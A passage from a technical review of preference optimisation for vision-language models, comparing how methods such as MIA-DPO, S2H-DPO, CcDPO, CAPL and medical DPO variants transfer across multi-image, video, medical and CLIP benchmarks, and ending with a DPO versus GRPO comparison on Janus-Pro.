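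The rule doesn't depend on whether the answer is wrong. If the model had answered "The car is white" with the same attention, that correct sentence could have become the rejected answer. The mistaken answer "red" would not have entered the training set if the model had placed 65% of its attention on the car. The final filter removes low-confidence answers, pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, and nearly identical pairs, such as "apple" and "apples". That would remove some of the correct answers marked as rejected, but not all.

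Selecting pairs by attention worked about as well as checking the answers. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare each answer with the known one and reject those that scored below 7 out of 10. LLaVA-v1.5 averaged 42.7 on the five multi-image tests after training on the resulting pairs, and 43.4 after training on the pairs selected by attention.

### What MIA-DPO gained

MIA-DPO raised LLaVA-v1.5's multi-image average by 3.0 points, using 28,900 pairs. With 23,100 pairs, it raised the average of the newer InternLM-XC2.5, which had already been trained on multi-image data, by 4.3 points, from 53.6 to 57.9. About half of that gain came from Mantis-Eval, where the score rose from 49.3 to 60.4, or roughly 24 more correct answers. Single-image averages hardly changed, going from 51.6 to 51.7 for LLaVA-v1.5 and from 74.2 to 73.5 for InternLM-XC2.5.

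On NLVR2, LLaVA-v1.5 rose from 52.1 to 54.2, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. InternLM-XC2.5 rose from 70.7 to 75.2, which moved it from 41% to 50% of the way between chance and a perfect score. The InternLM-XC2.5 result is more convincing because that model could already do the task.

The smaller experiments in the paper are hard to interpret because the scores vary so much. LLaVA-v1.5's BLINK score was 41.3 after one pass through the training data, 38.5 after two and 42.9 after three. Leaving out the final filter lowered the multi-image average from 43.4 to 42.3, mostly because BLINK fell to 38.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that the filter improves the data, but changing only the number of passes affected BLINK just as much.

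In one of these experiments, the researchers trained LLaVA-v1.5 on 20,000 pairs of one layout at a time and always tested it on images given as separate inputs. The multi-image average was 42.6 after training on sequences, 42.4 after grids and 42.7 after insets. The model receives a grid or an inset as a single picture, so it could improve on separate inputs without training on them. It still needed practice in picking out the relevant part of a crowded input, which ordinary single-image pairs do not provide.

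Some later evidence supports the idea that scattered attention causes errors. *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks* (2026) describes a model that spread its attention over all six images while describing the fifth. PulseFocus, a method that requires no training, concentrates attention on one image at a time. It raised an InternVL model's BLINK score from 50.45 to 54.18. Other gains were smaller: InternVL3.5-8B gained only about 1 point on MuirBench, a larger multi-image test, and Qwen3-VL-4B gained less than 1 point on either benchmark.

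### Three levels of question

MIA-DPO's questions always say where to look. Shukla and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of what people mean by reasoning over several images, and their method, S2H-DPO (April 2026), trains on three levels of question:

| Level | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What is the color of the car in Image 2?" | Look at one named image |
| 2 | "Do the cars in Image 1 and Image 3 have same color?" | Compare several named images |
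| 3 | "Which images contain a white car?" | Search all the images |

Each level has 20,000 pairs. Level 1 adds unrelated images, as MIA-DPO does. The two Level 2 tasks are recognising family relationships between faces and doing arithmetic with shapes and objects spread over several images. The correct answers come from existing labels or from the program that drew the images, so no model has to judge them.

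For level 3, a large captioning model describes one image, such as one of a peacock, and the researchers mix that image with images of other things. The prompt is "Caption the image containing a peacock", and the chosen answer is the description of the peacock. For the rejected answer, they ask the captioning model just to caption the images, which usually produces a summary of several images or a generic caption. They then discard the quarter of pairs whose two answers are most similar.

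A model can rank such a pair correctly without finding the peacock, simply by preferring a detailed description of one thing to a summary of many. A detailed caption of the wrong image would have been a better rejected answer, because both texts would then have had the same form.

S2H-DPO raised LLaVA-v1.5's average score across BLINK, Mantis-Eval and NLVR2 from 43.7 to 48.97, compared with 47.1 for MIA-DPO. The figures for MIA-DPO and the other methods compared are identical to those Liu and colleagues had published. Gains were smaller on newer models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average rose from 65.74 to 68.24, mainly because it gained 5.5 points on Mantis-Eval, or about 12 questions. Qwen3-VL-2B's average rose from 60.31 to 62.08, but its NLVR2 score was near chance both before training (49.71) and after (50.61). Single-image scores changed by no more than a point.

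The level 3 skill improved very little. Shukla and colleagues wrote 500 questions of the form "Which of the following images contains" a given object, each with three to five images, one of them right. The trained LLaVA-v1.5 answered 31.05% correctly, 6.94 points more than the original model. If the three sizes are equally common, guessing would average about 26%, so the original model scored slightly below chance and the trained model closed only about 7% of the gap between chance and a perfect score. The 31.05% figure is slightly off, since 31.05% of 500 is not a whole number of questions.

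### Why easy questions first did worse

"S2H" stands for "simple-to-hard", but the final method trains on all three levels together. Shukla and colleagues found that training LLaVA-v1.5 on level 1 first and then on harder questions gave worse results than training it on the harder questions alone.

| Harder questions used | Average after level 1 first | Average with no earlier level |
|---|---|---|
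| Level 2 | 44.83 | 48.13 |
| Level 3 | 44.24 | 47.27 |
| Levels 2 and 3, mixed | 45.56 | 46.53 |

Training on the levels one by one gave 45.55. Level 1 alone, for which the paper again uses MIA-DPO's published scores, gave 47.10. The second stage of training therefore removed most of the benefit of the first.

Shukla and colleagues attribute this to what level 1 teaches. A model can answer every level 1 question by finding the image number in the text and looking only at that image. They argue that the model keeps looking for a number even when a question requires a comparison or a search. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it, for example by checking whether the errors were concentrated on questions that name no image.

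Adding level 1 questions to a mixture of levels 2 and 3 raised the score from 46.53 to 48.97, the best result in the paper, so level 1 questions were not harmful in themselves. If the habit is the cause, mixing would prevent it from forming, because the image number is never a reliable guide across the whole training set. The sizes of these differences are uncertain, though. Level 2 alone scored higher than levels 2 and 3 together, and changing only the number of training passes had shifted MIA-DPO's BLINK scores by about 4 points.

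An experiment on video found the opposite. In *TEMPLE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-7B to prefer descriptions based on an intact video to descriptions based on a version damaged by dropping, shuffling or reversing clips. Larger changes made the pairs easier. Training on easy pairs alone worked better than training on hard pairs alone, and performance rose steadily when training moved from easy to hard pairs in four stages.

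The two results are compatible. In TEMPLE the task is always to describe the video, and only the size of the error changes, so nothing learned from the easy pairs is wrong for the hard ones. In S2H-DPO the kind of question changes, and the easy questions contain a clue that the hard ones lack. TEMPLE's evidence for its ordering is also limited, because it compares staged training with training on a single level of difficulty, and each new stage added another 6,385 pairs.

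### MIA-DPO in other researchers' hands

Shukla and colleagues also applied MIA-DPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the model's average fell from 65.74 to 58.30. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested MIA-DPO on two more models in *Zooming from Context to Cue*, as a baseline for their own method, CcDPO.

| Model | Source of results | Number of tests | Before | After MIA-DPO | After the rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
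| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | MIA-DPO paper | 5 | 40.4 | 43.4 | – |
| InternLM-XC2.5-7B | MIA-DPO paper | 5 | 53.6 | 57.9 | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | CcDPO paper | 7 | 62.5 | 61.9 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | CcDPO paper | 7 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | S2H-DPO paper | 3 | 65.74 | 58.30 | 68.24 |

One would expect this pattern if every group tuned its own method more carefully than its rivals'. The large fall on Qwen2.5-VL needs particular caution, because Shukla and colleagues may not have tested MIA-DPO as designed. The method is meant to take its rejected answers from the model it trains. Shukla and colleagues criticise it for needing new pairs for every model, but they do not report whether they made new pairs for Qwen2.5-VL or reused LLaVA's.

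Preference pairs generated by one model can lower another model's scores. In the TEMPLE experiments, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 52.9 on VideoMME, a general video test, after training on pairs from the larger Qwen2-VL-7B, compared with 54.6 after supervised training alone. On Vinoground, which tests the order of events, pairs from the smaller model helped the larger one almost as much as its own pairs did. With pairs from Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on some tests and got worse on others.

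Qwen2.5-VL's scores also fell unevenly, by 13 points on BLINK and 9 on Mantis-Eval, while its NLVR2 score stayed at 74.2. A model that had lost the ability to compare images should have done worse on NLVR2 as well, so the answer format may be the problem here too.

The CcDPO results are better evidence because they cover two models and more tests, and show where MIA-DPO does help. LLaVA-OneVision's score for finding a particular image in a long document rose from 71.7 to 81.1 after MIA-DPO. When asked to describe eight images in order, it covered 36.7% of the sequence, up from 10.3%. It also described fewer objects that were not there. Both tasks require the model to keep images separate, which MIA-DPO trains it to do. On MIBench, which has more questions about relations between images, the score fell from 73.6 to 67.8.

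### Pairs about the relations between images

CcDPO starts from descriptions instead of questions. For the three photographs in the example above, the chosen answer would describe the birds under "Image 1", the white car under "Image 2" and the red motorcycle under "Image 3". A rejected answer might leave out an image, describe some images in less detail, or swap the descriptions of the car and the motorcycle. A second stage marks a region in each image and contrasts the description of that region with the description of another region in the same image. A third stage uses input-image pairs. All 42,000 pairs come from existing descriptions.

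LLaVA-OneVision's MuirBench score rose from 42.5 to 44.8 after the first stage, to 47.8 after the second and to 48.6 after the third. The second stage, which taught the model to describe details within each image, produced the largest gain. The final model gained about 15 points on MuirBench's counting tasks and about 16 on finding similar images. Its score for putting images in order fell from 20.3 to 13.0, although Qwen2-VL's score on the same task rose from 9.3 to 18.8.

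Single-image performance rose slightly, from 68.5 to 69.7 for LLaVA-OneVision and from 73.8 to 74.1 for Qwen2-VL. On individual benchmarks, LLaVA-OneVision gained 5.5 points on HallusionBench, a hallucination test, but lost 2 on MMMU.

CAPL, a method from March 2026, targets the connections between images. In *Looking Back and Forth*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) call MIA-DPO's data "quasi single-image" because the added images have nothing to do with the question. They also point out that in most LVLMs, the tokens of a later image can draw on those of an earlier one, but not the other way round. CAPL adds the missing connections in half of the network's layers. To make a rejected answer, the researchers cut all connections between the images, so the model processes each one as if the others were absent. If the question is whether two photographs show the same car, the model then has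 to guess more. The chosen answer comes from the model with the extra connections, and the language model Qwen3 corrects it.

| Model | MuirBench, before | After CAPL | BLINK, before | After CAPL | NLVR2, before | After CAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.42 | 62.00 | 54.60 | 57.76 | 79.85 | 80.05 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.54 | 52.12 | 54.81 | 55.76 | 90.42 | 90.13 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Base | 57.84 | 60.57 | 58.17 | 61.33 | 84.98 | 84.87 |

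These gains took only 3,600 training samples. The extra connections alone added less than 1 point on either MuirBench or BLINK, so most of the improvement came from training. On GLM-4.1V, DPO scored 59.5 on MuirBench when the rejected answers were the model's ordinary wrong answers and 60.6 when they were generated with the connections cut, so cutting the connections accounts for about 1 point. The loss also includes a likelihood term on the chosen answers with a weight of 2 to 2.5, compared with 0.1 in MIA-DPO, so some of the gain probably comes from imitating answers that Qwen3 had corrected.

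The flat NLVR2 scores are surprising, because CAPL's connections should help a model compare two photographs. InternVL2.5 had little room to improve, but Qwen2.5-VL had plenty. S2H-DPO also raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on this test by only 0.4 points. Better results on BLINK and MuirBench do not show that a model has become better at comparing images in general.

CAPL's training contained no single-image tasks, yet single-image scores did not drop much. On POPE, the three models gained between 0.1 and 1.7 points. The share of GLM-4.1V's captions that included an invented object fell from 22.0% to 18.4%, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 0.7 points on MMBench, a general test. Together with the results for MIA-DPO, S2H-DPO and CcDPO, this suggests that multi-image preference training does little harm to single-image skills and improves them slightly, though not consistently.

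Other work shows that multi-image skills are uneven. *MIHBench* (2025) tested three kinds of multi-image hallucination and found that models had the most trouble counting objects across images and the least deciding whether two images showed the same thing. *MiCo* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on contrasts between images. The model improved on eight of MuirBench's 12 task types but got worse at BLINK's questions about one scene seen from several viewpoints.

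### From still images to video

Preferences about still images seem to carry over to video more easily than to questions that compare images. Every method in the first table raised LLaVA-v1.5's score on MVBench, the video test. Training on multi-image pairs gave no visible advantage there, as MIA-DPO, which uses them, gained 3.5 points, while HA-DPO, trained on single images, gained 4.6.

*LLaVA-Critic* (2024) reports a similar result for descriptions. LLaVA-OneVision went through three rounds of DPO on answers about single images, with a judge model choosing the better ones. Its score for detailed descriptions of videos rose from 3.75 to 3.87 in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 3.60 to 3.86 in the 72-billion-parameter version, compared with 4.00 for GPT-4V. Labels from LLaVA-RLHF's older reward model led to nearly the same scores, 3.84 and 3.85, so the transfer did not depend on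 one judge. The model may mostly have learned from still images to describe things fully and carefully, and the test does not show that it became better at following events.

Learning about time seems to require preference pairs in which time matters. Li, Li and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL-7B's descriptions of 19 videos with events that people had listed. About 74% of the events the model described were real, but it mentioned only 35% of the listed events. After training on pairs with dropped or reordered clips, followed by supervised training, the model averaged 26.3 on Vinoground, compared with 23.6 after supervised training alone. The difference was only 0.3 points on VideoMME as a whole, and for the 2-billion-parameter version it was half a point or less on both tests.

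Training on one aspect of video can weaken others. *VideoPASTA* (2025) divides its preference pairs into three kinds, with errors about time, space, or how frames relate to each other. Training on only the 2,300 pairs about time raised scores by 9.0 and 3.5 points on two video tests and lowered them by 4.8 and 4.6 on two others. Training on the pairs about relations between frames raised scores on all four tests, by 0.9 to 8.3 points.

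Transfer depends on the form of the answer as well as the kind of input. *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning* (2024) reports that video-SALMONN 2 became much worse at answering questions about videos after several rounds of DPO on video descriptions alone. It recovered only after further training that included questions.

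## Do better open-ended answers bring gains on other kinds of task?

Gains on open-ended questions carry over only weakly to tests with fixed answers. The clearest example comes from Wang, Zang and colleagues, who used their judge model, UnifiedReward, to train LLaVA-OneVision-7B. LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote ten answers to each question about an image, and UnifiedReward selected the best and worst by the two-step method described earlier for SDXL's pictures. The researchers then ran three passes of ordinary DPO on about 14,000 of these pairs. For comparison, they also trained the model with labels from an older judge, LLaVA-Critic, on questions from the same source.

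| Test | Form of answer | Before | LLaVA-Critic's labels | UnifiedReward's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVABench | Open | 90.3 | 100.3 | 101.4 |
| WildVision | Open | 54.9 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| LLaVABench-Wilder | Open | 67.8 | 71.6 | 75.0 |
| LiveBench | Open | 77.1 | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MMHal-Bench (0–6) | Open | 3.19 | 3.91 | 4.01 |
| MMBench | Multiple choice | 80.9 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| MathVista | Option or short answer | 62.6 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
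| DocVQA | Short answer | 87.2 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| TextVQA | Short answer | 80.1 | 79.2 | 79.5 |

A language model grades the answers on the first five tests. LLaVABench scores can exceed 100 because they are relative to the grade of a reference answer. All five scores rose clearly, whichever judge supplied the labels, but each score on the other four tests changed by less than a point.

LLaVA-Video-7B, trained in the same way on questions about videos, shows the same split. GPT-3.5 accepted 65.0% of its answers on the open-ended MSRVTT test, up from 52.8%, and the model gained 8.6 points on MSVD and 7.8 on TGIF, which are similar tests. On multiple-choice tests, it gained 1.4 points on MLVU, 0.3 on LongVideoBench and 0.2 on Video-MME (from 63.3 to 63.5). A lack of room for improvement cannot explain the small gains, since Video-MME and MathVista both started near 63.

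### Format, grading or eyesight

Wang, Zang and colleagues point out that the video pairs contained no multiple-choice questions, and they take the steady scores on multiple-choice tests as a sign of robustness. The lack of such questions in training could also explain why the scores did not rise. But scores also barely changed on DocVQA and TextVQA, which ask for a few words of free text that a program compares with accepted answers. The results therefore correspond more closely to how answers are graded than to whether questions offer options.

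The graders may simply give fuller answers higher grades. GPT-3.5 cannot see the videos, so it has to rely on a reference answer, and a longer reply is more likely to include what the reference contains. The size of the gains is consistent with this. On MSRVTT the share of accepted answers rose by 12.2 points, but the average grade rose only from 3.24 to 3.45 out of 5. That is less than 2 grade points for each additional accepted answer, so many of these answers may have been close to acceptable before. Answer lengths would be the obvious check, but the results tables do not include them. Length did explain part of the gain in Janus-Pro's answers.

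Another explanation is that DPO may mostly change how a model answers and have little effect on what it can recognise in an image. A model that describes more of what it already recognises would score higher with a grader but no higher on a test of reading or counting. This explanation overlaps with the one about graders, because giving fuller answers is one way a model can change how it answers.

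### Six sets of pairs on one model

A comparison of preference datasets helps to separate these explanations. In *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-7B with DPO on six sets of preference pairs, using the same settings each time. Five sets came from other groups, and the sixth, IPA, is their own. The table shows how the model's scores changed after training on each set, for two open-ended tests (LLaVABench and MM-Vet) and two that are wholly or mostly multiple-choice (MMStar and MMMU).

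| Pairs | LLaVABench | MM-Vet | MMMU | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 76.6 | 63.1 | 53.8 | 60.7 |
| RLHF-V | 0.0 | −2.7 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| RLAIF-V | +2.2 | −4.9 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| VLFeedback | +4.8 | −2.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Topic-Overwrite | +2.3 | −3.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| MMPR | +6.9 | −1.4 | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| IPA | +7.4 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +1.0 |

LLaVABench scores rose with every set except RLHF-V, while MMMU and MMStar scores mostly stayed the same. This matches the pattern for LLaVA-OneVision. MM-Vet is an exception, because its questions are also open-ended and graded by a language model, yet its score fell with five of the six sets. So a change in how a model writes its answers can raise its score with one grader and lower it with another, and "open-ended" is too broad a category to predict where a model will improve.

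Scores from two Qwen models also suggest that LLaVABench measures something other than visual ability. Before any preference training, the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat Qwen2-VL-7B by about 4 points on both MMMU and MMStar but scored 1.4 points lower on LLaVABench. Training on the IPA pairs then raised its LLaVABench score from 75.2 to 87.3.

IPA's 89,000 pairs differ from the others in what counts as a good answer. The researchers start from questions with known answers. Several models write responses, some from a blurred or noisy version of the image, and another model revises them. A verifier accepts a response only if it implies the known answer without contradicting any part of it, omits no critical detail and does what the question asked. Accepted responses become the chosen ones in the pairs, and failed responses become the rejected ones. The researchers also removed the options from a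 random share of the multiple-choice source questions.

IPA was the only set that improved scores on all nine tests in the comparison, which also covered hallucination and reading. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gains on MMMU and MMStar were larger, at 2.2 and 1.8 points. Checking answers for correctness therefore seems to help with fixed-answer tests. But the LLaVABench score still rose far more, even though the sources included multiple-choice questions, so a lack of practice with that format is probably not the main reason for the gap. These gains are only roughly comparable, because LLaVABench is scored as a relative grade and MMStar as the percentage of correct answers.

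The IPA pairs may also teach models to give fuller answers. The revision step is meant to turn an answer like "Yes" into a sentence that says where in the picture a cat is. When Wang, Liao and colleagues trained the weaker LLaVA-v1.5-7B on all the pairs, its performance fell, and they had to remove responses of more than 150 words before it improved. They suspect that the model's low-resolution encoder could not make out the details described in the long answers.

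### Can DPO improve what a model sees?

The best evidence that DPO can improve a model's visual perception comes from Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*. They joined Qwen2.5 language models to SigLIP2 vision encoders and trained them on 3.2 million examples. They then trained one copy of each model with DPO on 20,000 pairs from MMPR, and another with SFT on the chosen answers from the same pairs. This training updated every part of the model, including the vision encoder, which some other set-ups freeze.

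A model built on a 3-billion-parameter language model averaged 63.9 across 16 benchmarks after DPO and 62.3 after SFT. DPO led by 3.3 points on reading text and charts and by 2.2 on tests that focus on visual detail, but by only 0.1 on questions that depend mostly on knowledge. If DPO had changed only the style of the answers, scores on the knowledge questions would probably have risen too. On NaturalBench, where a model that ignores the images scores zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter version got 25.1% of the question groups right after DPO and 16.5% after SFT.

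Song and colleagues then tested the encoders without their language models. They froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one typical comparison, accuracy was 50.5% with the encoder from the DPO model and 48.5% with the one from the SFT model. The classifier produces no text, so the difference cannot come from wording.

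They also attached the frozen encoders to a fresh language model and trained the combination on ordinary instruction data. The average score was 52.4 with the original SigLIP2 encoder, 54.6 with the SFT encoder and 55.6 with the DPO encoder. Most of the improvement therefore came from training that the SFT and DPO encoders had in common, and DPO added about a point.

How much DPO itself improved the models is less clear, because the main comparison is with SFT and not with the model before training on the pairs. SFT performed poorly on some of this data. When 80% of the examples were long or contained special reasoning markers, the SFT model's average fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while the DPO model's hardly changed. When the researchers kept only pairs whose chosen answer had fewer than 30 words, DPO's overall lead in the 3-billion-parameter model shrank from 1.7 points to 0.5. Its lead on text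 and charts fell to 0.1, but its lead on visual detail stayed at 2.2, which is the strongest reason to think that DPO changed what the model could perceive in images.

Wang, Liao and colleagues also tested MMPR, as one of six datasets, on Qwen2-VL-7B. Training on it raised the original model's HallusionBench score by 3.4 points, hardly changed its reading score and lowered its MMStar score by 2.2 points. They used more of the data, trained only small added layers and started from a stronger model, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. But preference training can beat SFT without greatly improving the starting model.

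### Text-only ability

Training on images can make a language model worse at handling plain text. Song and colleagues tested for this with three text-only benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model, SFT | 30.7 | 45.8 | 33.4 |
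| 0.5B model, DPO | 38.1 | 45.3 | 34.7 |
| 1.5B model, SFT | 34.7 | 55.4 | 57.7 |
| 1.5B model, DPO | 46.8 | 56.9 | 57.3 |

The DPO models scored much higher than the SFT models on MMLU and about the same on the other two tests. Song and colleagues suggest that the preference data covers some of the same subjects as MMLU. This overlap cannot explain the whole difference, because DPO and SFT used the same questions and chosen answers. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the smaller SFT model was only slightly above chance, and SFT may have damaged an ability that MMLU measures. Without scores from before the training, we cannot tell whether DPO restored text ability or only harmed it less than SFT did.

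The preference pairs in this experiment included images, so the experiment does not test whether training on text-only pairs improves answers about images, or whether a model that learns to refuse a dangerous request in text will also refuse it when the request appears in an image.

### Nine variants on medical images

In medicine, DPO improved short answers more reliably than long ones. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared nine DPO variants on two medical LVLMs, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, each with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 10,000 instructions from each model's training data and used them both for SFT and to build the preference pairs.

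They then tested the models on five datasets. Three contain questions about X-rays, scans and tissue slides, and the researchers averaged accuracy across them. The fourth has 164 captioned images from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical exams, and the fifth has 1,031 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. For captions and reports, a language model split the reference text into single clinical statements. Completeness is the share of these statements that the tested model's text supports, so a long answer scores well only if it contains the right findings. Contradiction is the share that the text contradicts.

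The table shows the results for LLaVA-Med, with and without the added likelihood term for two of the variants.

| Training, with the rejected side of the pair | Questions, accuracy | Captions, completeness | Captions, contradiction | Reports, completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 9.1 | 19.6 | 15.8 |
| SFT (no rejected side) | 41.0 | 9.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Text with errors by GPT-4o | 41.3 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 11.0 |
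| The same, with likelihood term | 42.0 | 10.7 | 19.2 | 13.1 |
| Model's own answer to a noisy image | 39.0 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| The same, with likelihood term | 40.6 | 9.9 | 21.2 | 13.1 |
| Worse of the model's own answers | 39.0 | 9.1 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| Noisy image | 40.0 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Image with noise on the key region | 41.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| mDPO: cropped image and the answer to it | 41.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 12.8 |
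| MMedPO: noise on the key region and GPT-4o's errors | 40.1 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 10.8 |

All nine DPO variants improved accuracy on the questions, but so did SFT. Only three variants beat SFT on LLaVA-Med, and only four did on HuatuoGPT-Vision. On the latter, SFT raised accuracy from 49.1% to 51.9%, while the DPO variants reached between 49.6% and 53.2%. Only the variant with GPT-4o's errors beat SFT on both models. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of DPO may come from the additional training.

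LLaVA-Med's reports got worse under SFT and under seven of the nine variants. The other two variants had gained only 0.3 points each on the questions. These results suggest a trade-off between short and long answers on LLaVA-Med, but not on HuatuoGPT-Vision. HuatuoGPT-Vision's completeness on reports stayed within about a point of its starting value whatever the training, and the variant that ranks the model's own answers gained 3.6 points on the questions with no loss on reports. Kim and colleagues warn that many of the differences on captions and reports are no larger than the variation between runs.

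Two experts also examined 40 captions and 40 reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. DPO did better in their review than on the automatic scores. The original model badly misread the image in 82.5% of the captions, compared with 85% after SFT, 67.5% after MMedPO and 50% after training on GPT-4o's errors. For reports, the figures were 82.5%, 77.5%, 60% and 57.5%, in the same order.

Minor errors replaced many of the severe ones. With GPT-4o's errors as the rejected text, the share of captions with minor misreadings rose from 7.5% to 30%, and only 20% of captions were free of misreadings, up from 10%. The model mistook the type of image (for example, calling a tissue slide a photograph) in 5 cases instead of 11, but it named the wrong body part in 11 instead of 6. In reports, it was too vague about location in 22 cases, up from 9. Writing "right lung" instead of "right lower lobe"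 is safer but less useful. mDPO's lower object coverage on everyday photographs may reflect the same shift towards safer statements.

Kim and colleagues then built 10,000 new pairs around four kinds of error the experts had found: the wrong type of image, the wrong side or position, the wrong body part, and vagueness about location. GPT-4o changed one detail in a correct answer, such as "right" to "left", and kept the length and tone the same. The researchers searched for a rejected image that differed in the same detail.

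Accuracy on the medical questions rose to about 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier variant. Accuracy was almost the same after training on the answer pairs (45.5%), the input-image pairs (45.6%) or both (45.4%), so the choice of errors seems to have mattered more than the choice of loss. On questions about location, accuracy doubled from 10.0% to 20.8% but was still very low.

The SFT model in the comparison was trained on the original 10,000 examples and not on the targeted ones, so the experiment does not separate the effect of DPO from that of better-chosen data. The comparison also covers only the short questions, not the captions and reports where the experts had found the errors.

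### Teaching CLIP to ignore misleading labels

CLIP, the model that matches images with texts, is known to be misled by writing in an image. It may match a photograph of a dog with the word "cat" written on it to the caption "an image of a cat". Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, used preference training to correct this. They added misleading words to photographs of 100 kinds of object. In the answer pair for each photograph, the chosen text was the true caption and the rejected text was the caption that matched the added word.

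CLIP does not write text, but the similarity between its vector for an image, I(m), and its vector for a caption, T(y), gives each caption in a fixed list a probability:

π(y | m) = exp( I(m) · T(y) / τ ) / sum of the same expression over all captions in the list

The constant τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. Afzali and colleagues keep the text network frozen. The sum in the denominator cancels when they compare two captions, and the DPO margin becomes

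β × [ I(m) − I₀(m) ] · [ T(y⁺) − T(y⁻) ] / τ

where I₀(m) is the image's vector before training. Training therefore moves the image's vector towards the true caption and away from the misleading one. To protect CLIP's other abilities, the researchers add a penalty whenever its predictions for ordinary, unlabelled photographs drift from those of the original model. They also average the weights over the course of training in a way that gives the original model a lasting share.

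| Training images | Test images | Ordinary images, before | After DPO | Misleading labels, before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object | ImageNetV2 | 54.2% | 53.8% | 33.2% | 49.2% |
| Food | Food | 78.9% | 79.2% | 51.4% | 76.1% |
| Food | Scenes | 61.0% | 61.9% | 35.3% | 55.6% |

The last row shows real transfer. A model that had learned to ignore words on pictures of food also ignored them on pictures of places, and became no worse at recognising ordinary scenes. On ImageNetV2, a set of everyday photographs, DPO recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy that the model had lost because of the words.

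Afzali and colleagues also took the model trained on 100 kinds of object and tested it on eight specialised image collections. Average accuracy with misleading labels rose from 31.3% to 49.0%, compared with 46.3% for the best earlier method. The effect on ordinary images varied. Accuracy fell from 44.6% to 39.4% on textures and from 58.7% to 56.0% on car models, but rose from 43.0% to 49.3% on satellite pictures. A heavier penalty preserved more accuracy on ordinary images but made the model less resistant to misleading labels.

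A program added the words in these tests. On RTA-100, which has 1,000 photographs with real written labels, preference training raised accuracy from 47.2% to 60.4%. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that leaves CLIP unchanged and inserts a learned token into the captions, reached 58.0%, so preference training had only a small advantage there.

CLIP's resistance to labels also makes it worse at reading. In a further experiment, the researchers trained an additional layer whose strength they could adjust afterwards. Turning it up made CLIP favour the object, and turning it down made it favour the written word. Each gain in recognising objects came with a loss in reading. That loss is harmless when sorting photographs of dogs, but it is a drawback for any task that depends on signs, labels or documents.

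## Does DPO transfer less well than other training methods?

DPO may transfer slightly less well than GRPO, but the only close comparison is in image generation, and the difference there is small. DPO usually transfers at least as well as SFT. Developers of some open LVLMs train first with DPO or a variant, then with an online method.

### Fixed pairs, fresh outputs and good answers alone

SFT learns from good answers alone, and DPO from pairs that normally exist before training begins. GRPO instead scores a group of fresh outputs for each prompt and calculates an advantage for each output:

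A = (output's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

GRPO makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a judge scores four images of a white car beside a red motorcycle at 2, 3, 3 and 4. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. A DPO dataset built from the same four images would pair the best with the worst. On the next pass through the data, DPO trains on those two images again, while GRPO generates and scores four new ones.

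Fresh outputs might help with transfer because they contain the mistakes the model makes now, whereas fixed pairs go out of date. GRPO also adjusts only outputs that the model produces, which may disturb the model's other abilities less. But GRPO relies on the judge throughout training, which gives the model more chances to exploit the judge's faults.

### DPO and GRPO on the same image generator

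Tong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with DPO and with GRPO on 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, using four images per prompt and the same reward models. The run times were also similar. With HPS as the reward model, DPO took 2.99 hours and GRPO took 2.92. Training took 0.67 hours of the DPO run, and generating and scoring the images took the rest.

The transfer test used GenEval, whose prompts are short and begin with "a photo of", while those in T2I-CompBench are long and detailed. The table shows scores after training with each judge.

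| Judge | T2I-CompBench, DPO | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | GenEval, DPO | GenEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 53.90 | 50.49 | 77.31 | 79.18 |
| ImageReward | 55.67 | 49.76 | 77.67 | 79.26 |
| UnifiedReward | 53.91 | 48.01 | 80.03 | 80.99 |
| A fine-tuned LVLM judge | 55.10 | 53.11 | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools | 57.81 | 50.01 | 78.86 | 79.44 |

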